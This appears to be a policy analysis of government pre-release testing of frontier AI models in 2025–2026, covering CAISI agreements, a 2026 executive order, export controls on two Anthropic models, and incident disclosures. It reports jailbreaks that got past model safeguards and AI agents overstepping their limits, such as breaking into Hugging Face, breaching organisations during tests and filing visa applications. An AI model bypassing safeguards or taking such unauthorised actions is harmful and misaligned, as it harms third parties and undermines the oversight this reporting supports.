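OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) indicates that the company gave CAISI less access than UK AISI. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and then attacked the released version. UK AISI received models with safeguards removed, unreleased versions of the company's filters and the written-out reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may be because the British team was looking for ways around defences against biological misuse, while the American team was looking for security flaws in a product.

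The companies also reported acting on what the testers found. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. Neither of the 2024 summaries describes comparable changes in company behaviour.

These fixes are only limited evidence of leverage. A company has good commercial reasons to fix a flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's computer, and it would probably do so whoever reported it. A stronger test would be a case in which testers wanted a company to delay a profitable model and the company disagreed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a case, and both call the work voluntary. Both also have an interest in appearing cooperative. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic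 to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the institutes' work led to improvements, but it refers readers to the companies' own posts for details, whereas in 2024 the institutes published their own reports with scores and methods.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, that allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Specialists from across the government may take part through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had also formed partnerships in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, and the General Services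 Administration, but neither is a developer.

The announcement is the best official evidence of how much access had grown. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas the 2025 mission statement referred only to unclassified evaluations. Testers there can use secret information about real threats, but they will be able to publish less of what they find.

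The figure of 40 covers evaluations both before and after release. NIST did not break it down by company or date, so outsiders cannot tell how often a developer provided a model early enough for the findings to matter. The word "frequently" also implies that developers sometimes kept their safeguards on, and NIST did not say who made that decision.

NIST said that the older agreements had been "renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The announcement does not set out the changes, so the new versions might give testers more or less than the old ones did. The government could also revise them without the public learning of it.

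The announcement also does not mention any penalty, any duty to wait for results or any way to stop a release. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, who similarly spoke of "collaborative work" to test the company's models and assess their safeguards. Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time.

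The access score therefore stays at 1, although it now applies to five developers instead of two. The increase is still significant because the five include most of the leading American companies. If only two take part, each may worry that testing will slow it down while its rivals go ahead. A company that refuses also stands out more when its main competitors have all agreed. But Amazon and Meta, which both signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, do not appear in NIST's announcements of August 2024 or May 2026, and no law required them to join.

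The announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website within a week. On 11 May the department's link to it led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Removing the page did not in itself end the agreements, but the department had withdrawn its own account of terms it had never published in full.

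The institute was also struggling to keep a director. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days in the job, shortly before Chris Fall took over. Fall resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). AP put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

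By then the institute, renamed again as CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. After an earlier renaming in 2025, it had released some findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose open-weight models it could test without an agreement. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports had stopped. Two former officials told AP that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials there might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention.

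Testers may still be getting early access, and companies may still be fixing the problems testers find, but outsiders can no longer check this against published results as they could in 2024. Without legal powers, the institute has few ways to put pressure on companies, and not publishing results removes one of them, since a company has less reason to worry about a bad result that the public will never see. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

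## What did the 2026 US executive order change?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after the US institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order created a second way for the federal government to examine models before release and put the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models qualified. Developers could still refuse to take part.

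Officials had considered a tougher 90-day review, which the order replaced with a 30-day testing window, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

### What section 3 provides

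Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to build a classified benchmark to test models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and officials from the Department of War. "Such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold or to judging individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both.

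The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never be covered. The institute's own tests had included biology since 2024.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework together with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. These partners are organisations, such as critical infrastructure operators, that could use the model to strengthen their defences before it is widely available.

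In the order, the 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, although news reports have often described them as the period before public release. If a developer used the full 30 days and then gave its partners a month, the government would see the model two months before the public.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the government could still use another law against a developer. It did so that month when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer worried about leaks would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law for protection.

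### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer is finishing a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. If every step went ahead, the process would run as follows.

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered. It may decline to ask, and the order does not require it to report that the model exists. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their training plans.
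2. Officials run the classified benchmark. Before release they need the developer to give them access to a closed model, and it may decline. If it agrees, officials share their assessment only "as appropriate", so the developer may not learn how close the model came to the threshold.
3. The NSA's director designates the model as covered. The developer has no veto over this decision, but the designation does not oblige it to do anything.
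4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. It may decline, or offer a shorter period. The order does not specify whether testers should receive a version without safeguards.
5. The developer and the government choose trusted partners. The order tells them to "collaborate" and gives neither side the final word. The developer may skip this step.
6. The developer releases the model. It may do so before the tests are finished or despite a bad result, because the order gives officials no way to stop a release.

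The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways dangerous models could escape scrutiny: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which resources and organisations the technical work would need.

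### The framework finalised in August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been finished by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies could read the terms, which the White House did not release to the public.

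Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework for closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it did not clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible, which would make the results more relevant to what users receive but leave less time to fix serious problems. A mixed group of officials would run the review in high-security environments that log access in detail.

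One reported term would limit employees' access while a model is under review. If this applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan suggests, it would cover a company's internal use of a model before release, which most testing arrangements miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, although officials were considering adding them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Leaving them out exempts the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though the government can test those without the developers' permission.

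The framework was still unpublished as of 10 September, CBS News reported, and neither the companies nor the government had to disclose the results of a review or whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing that month, and called the process "productive". His statement is good evidence that OpenAI took part, but it doesn't show how long officials had the model, whether they designated it as covered, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

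Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies can release their products and which customers get access.

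The government replied on 30 October by withholding all 30 records. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by a small website called Bot Mutiny. It summarises the index of withheld records that the government supplied in the case. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* separately confirms the refusal.

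The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

Even with their contents withheld, those messages reveal more than the White House's public statements. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the framework was finished. The government also said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This supports part of Protect Democracy's complaint, because it suggests that officials have real influence over which customers get a model early, but it does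 not show that they decide whether a company can release one.

The government's reasons for secrecy also changed. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that the government did not have to publicize documents just because they were unclassified. By October the government was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim in the documents it reviewed.

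### Where this left the institute

The order does not name the US institute. It requires the departments in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, on section 3 as a whole. But NIST is not on the list of those the NSA's director must consult when making the determination about covered models.

The institute kept testing models, but other officials made the important decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reports that the institute was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The institute's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but the tests apparently had little effect on the outcome.

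According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration had also told the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. This claim relies on unnamed sources. Congress asked for an explanation in August, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

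The institute has continued to publish guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for developers whose AI agents take unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include notifying the government. Unlike the earlier evaluations, this guidance is meant for companies and does not inform the public about what models can do.

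That document used the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late September, Trump had ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Under the order, the new term covered the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Renaming the institute therefore gave it no new powers or subject matter.

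A change in who directs the institute's staff would matter much more, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described a similar but informal arrangement. People in different positions gave these accounts, which broadly agree, so some shift towards the White House is likely. The institute formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

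A White House official told The Information that the move would solve coordination problems by bringing the institute's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. The events of June lend this some support, because people with direct access to the president decided what happened to Anthropic's models. Good test results are of little use if those people never see them or don't take them seriously.

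Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, one of the critics, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to shape policy. Another critic, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

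Nobody has produced an example of the softened findings that critics fear, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one without published evaluations. To answer the critics, the White House could let the institute resume publishing, with classified details removed, and still keep its staff close to the president.

Supporters of the move also hope it will bring more money, but the institute's annual allocation had not risen by November. A loan from a federal technology fund had brought its total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and write its existing duties into law. That would make the institute harder for a president to sideline, though it would still have no right to demand a model.

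### The argument over voluntary testing

In the order's first section, the administration argues that America leads in AI because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It accepts that advanced models create new national security problems and proposes to solve them by working closely with the companies, so that the best and most secure technology is deployed quickly. On this view, defenders should get powerful models early, and a licensing system would delay access for them as well as everyone else.

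Cooperation has produced results that a new law might have taken years to deliver. Within two months of the order, the leading American developers had discussed a common procedure with the government and, according to Nolan, those at the August meeting had agreed to it. OpenAI then submitted its most powerful model. But these companies had reasons to cooperate anyway, including a wish to avoid regulation, and no developer has yet tested the framework by refusing.

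Some critics think the framework requires too little. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in the open, and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill for that purpose.

Others think the order is too demanding. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, once most large developers take part, those that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation, and the voluntary procedure could become the expected standard of care. Developers would then be following rules that have classified thresholds and were never open to public comment. Foreign developers have another reason to stay out, because taking part means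 giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

Both objections can be correct. A framework with no legal force may do nothing about a developer determined to refuse, but still put considerable pressure on one that needs the government's goodwill. According to Mondaq, companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny. How seriously they take that risk depends on the other laws officials could use against them.

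The Federation of American Scientists has a narrower complaint, that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. There are currently no criteria for trusted partners, and the federation wants NIST to publish some. Both changes would allow the tests themselves to stay secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute similarly told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

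The framework has the same scores, on the scale from 0 to 3, as the institute's agreements had before June. Access scores 1, because companies have agreed to it and can lawfully withdraw. Sanctions score 0. Exit scores 1, because under the order itself a company that leaves risks nothing worse than lost goodwill and early suspicion. But the order added a government benchmark, a role for the NSA and a procedure for early access by defenders, so the government may now learn more from developers that cooperate.

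### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

In September the companies made two further sets of promises. One was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. The one-page document says each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Its firmest promise is that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The former CFIUS official writing in Homeland Security Newswire found it less detailed than the 2023 commitments and noted that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

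The accord's six signatories differ from the companies with testing agreements. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither appears in NIST's announcements of testing agreements, and signing did not commit them to let government testers examine a model. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and made the accord more concrete. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to have an outside auditor and an in-house team to oversee the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. The companies would also announce by then a process for controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and each company would "aim" to have an independent board committee review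 its compliance by the same date.

Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But each company hires its own auditor, and the milestones Reuters lists include no duty to show the auditor's findings to the government and no penalty for missing a date. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The accord scores 0 for access and sanctions, and 1 for exit, because abandoning a promise made beside the president would be embarrassing.

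The other promise was to have embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could learn about training runs, internal use and near misses that a government tester with 30 days' access to a finished model would probably never see.

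The companies would still control the arrangement because, as the Associated Press points out, they can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had already faced such limits when they worked in OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asked what role remains for government testing if the largest developers are encouraged to set up internal evaluations and hire their own outside evaluators. Private evaluators may well find more than the institute does, but the government will learn what they find only if the developer agrees to share it or a law requires the developer to.

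## Has the US government compelled a developer?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models under export law, and the company switched them off for every customer. In the clearest earlier case of compulsion, the government required only information. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reported that companies covered by President Biden's executive order began sending safety test results to the same department in January 2024. The US institute, called CAISI in June 2026, is also part of the Commerce Department but had no power of its own to restrict a model.

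### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

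According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private evaluators and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. The administration still tried to stop the release but failed, according to an Axios report cited in Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

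Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported bypassing some of Fable 5's safeguards and getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If these accounts are right, officials turned to compulsion only after persuasion failed.

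Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He did not specify the danger.

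Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission covered organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Bove says it covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

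Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a technology will reach someone who should not have it. In the letter of 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic undertook to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

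As reported, these terms include no deadline, inspector or fixed penalty, which makes them much looser than a CFIUS agreement. But Lutnick could reimpose the controls with another letter, so Anthropic had a strong reason to keep its commitments.

### Can export law cover access to a model?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Exporters can normally work out whether they need a licence by reading the regulations of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

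The regulations also contain a "deemed export" rule. Rozenshtein explains that a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the US is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence for a French engineer in San Francisco as well as for a customer in Paris.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export powers to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this letter's breadth was unprecedented, since such letters usually concern specific customers. The Biden administration had briefly added model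 weights to the list of controlled technology, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order covered all foreign nationals, and he did not identify any military intelligence use of the models. He also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

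Someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply may not even have received an export, because they never see the weights. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

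The government has some plausible replies. A foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a process called distillation, so access may eventually transfer much of the technology. The regulations also define "technology" to include information necessary for developing controlled items, which a model's answer could contain. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology. She argues that if officials feared a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking capabilities, it would be cautious to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

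The argument about dangerous answers could justify controlling those answers, but Lutnick controlled the whole model, including harmless uses such as recipes and tax returns. According to Rozenshtein, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but Harvard Law Review calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

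Anthropic complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department could not treat cloud access as a release of technology. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether the department had followed the consultation process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required. He explained that these letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that is required for licence applications (S&P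 Global, 2026). Officials can therefore use the letters quickly, but few people outside the Commerce Department have to agree first.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem.

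Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company tested less capable models, including rivals' models and several of its own, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

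Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result. But it named the models it used, several of which were public, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim. The government published no comparable evidence. Officials might still have reasonably worried that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards pointed to a larger one that the next jailbreak could exploit, because only those safeguards kept users from the capabilities of Mythos 5.

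That worry would apply to other companies' models too, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so some observers suspected the government was singling the company out. The published evidence does not establish the motive.

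Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay days before the letter arrived.

The order interrupted sales of the product and also changed it. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product less useful to customers. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 despite broken safeguards, but in 2026 a bypass that the company considered minor kept a far more important product off the market for more than two weeks. Models had become much more dangerous by then, but the government had also found a way to act on its concerns.

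### Did the institute advise on the controls?

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, so its staff probably contributed evidence to that decision.

"Extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's summary of the testers' view, and the institute has since stopped publishing its evaluations. If the summary is accurate, the institute's testers thought well of the same safeguards that department officials had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

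The institute's role in imposing the controls is less clear. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, handled assessments. He did not describe any particular test. His answer implies that the institute's work informed the order, but Transformer had described its role as peripheral. Both accounts could be true if officials had the institute's results but gave them little weight.

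By the end of June at the latest, the institute was in practice advising officials who could restrict a model. BIS held that power and Lutnick made the announcements, so the institute did not decide anything itself. But its findings could now affect whether a company was allowed to sell its product abroad, unlike the findings it shared with developers in 2024.

This could make developers less open with testers. In 2025 Anthropic gave the institute a record of known weaknesses in its safeguards, and a company might hesitate to do that if the same department could use the record to justify an export order. But a company takes a bigger risk by hiding a weakness, because officials may hear about it from someone else, as they did in June. Anthropic responded to that episode by offering testers more.

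### Is later cooperation still voluntary?

On 30 June Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the testers, contribute computing power, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The company said these commitments reflected new proposals and nearly two years of collaboration. It described the industry standard it hoped to develop as voluntary.

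No law requires Anthropic to keep these promises. But in July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary testing framework in the June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. A developer can still lawfully refuse a test, but it has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

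OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the pressure reached beyond one company. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. This timing does not prove that OpenAI feared an order, because it might have limited the release of a model with strong hacking skills anyway.

Access that depends on a developer's consent scores higher on the 0 to 3 scale when officials can legally punish the developer for withdrawing that consent. The federal government's access score therefore rises from 1 to 2. It stays below 3 because the government has used export controls against a company that had already allowed testing, but not yet against one that refused. Sanctions and exit both score 3 because Anthropic resisted a request to withdraw a model and then lost all of that model's customers for more than two weeks. An American developer could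 not easily escape by moving, because taking the model abroad would itself be an export.

These scores are for the Commerce Department as a whole. The institute's agreements still score 1 for access and 0 for sanctions. The department's higher scores depend on a reading of export law that a court might reject.

The power also has practical limits. A licence requirement for foreign nationals stops all use of a model only if the developer cannot tell which users are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify these users and prepare to block them. A developer that could do this reliably could keep serving American customers. Export law would do little about a dangerous model that only American staff used inside the company. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, so a developer that had published a model's weights might have a defence.

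### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had pressured the same company for a different purpose. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 defence officials warned that they might use the Defense Production Act to gain more authority over Anthropic's products, or declare the company a supply chain risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon chose the supply chain risk designation and announced it on 27 February.

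National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 3 March Hegseth made a formal finding under FASCSA, a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. It also designated the company under a second, narrower statute. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

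On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under the narrower statute and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. The law covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this included training a model to refuse certain tasks, even without malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, but the designation remained in force.

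This sanction was severe, but it did not serve a safety institute's purpose, because the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling could allow similar action against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A developer might then lose military work because its restrictions are too strong, while still risking an export order if its safeguards are weak.

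The dispute also shows that even a severe sanction may not change a company's behaviour. Anthropic sued instead of dropping its restrictions. It gave way much faster in June, when the government threatened its ordinary customers.

### Who told the government about the 2026 incidents?

Export controls can keep a product off the market, but officials can't use them to find out what has gone wrong inside a company. During 2026, the government relied heavily on companies' disclosures for that information. The table gives the dates of four incidents or groups of incidents.

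| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role later that month |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| OpenAI's models interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed this in late September |
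| Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications | One in May and 19 in August | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |

A company was the first to report each incident. In the Hugging Face case, that company was the victim, and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An Anadolu Agency report of July 2026 describes the three breaches. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes the contacts with government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said its models had read only public information there and had not compromised any system.

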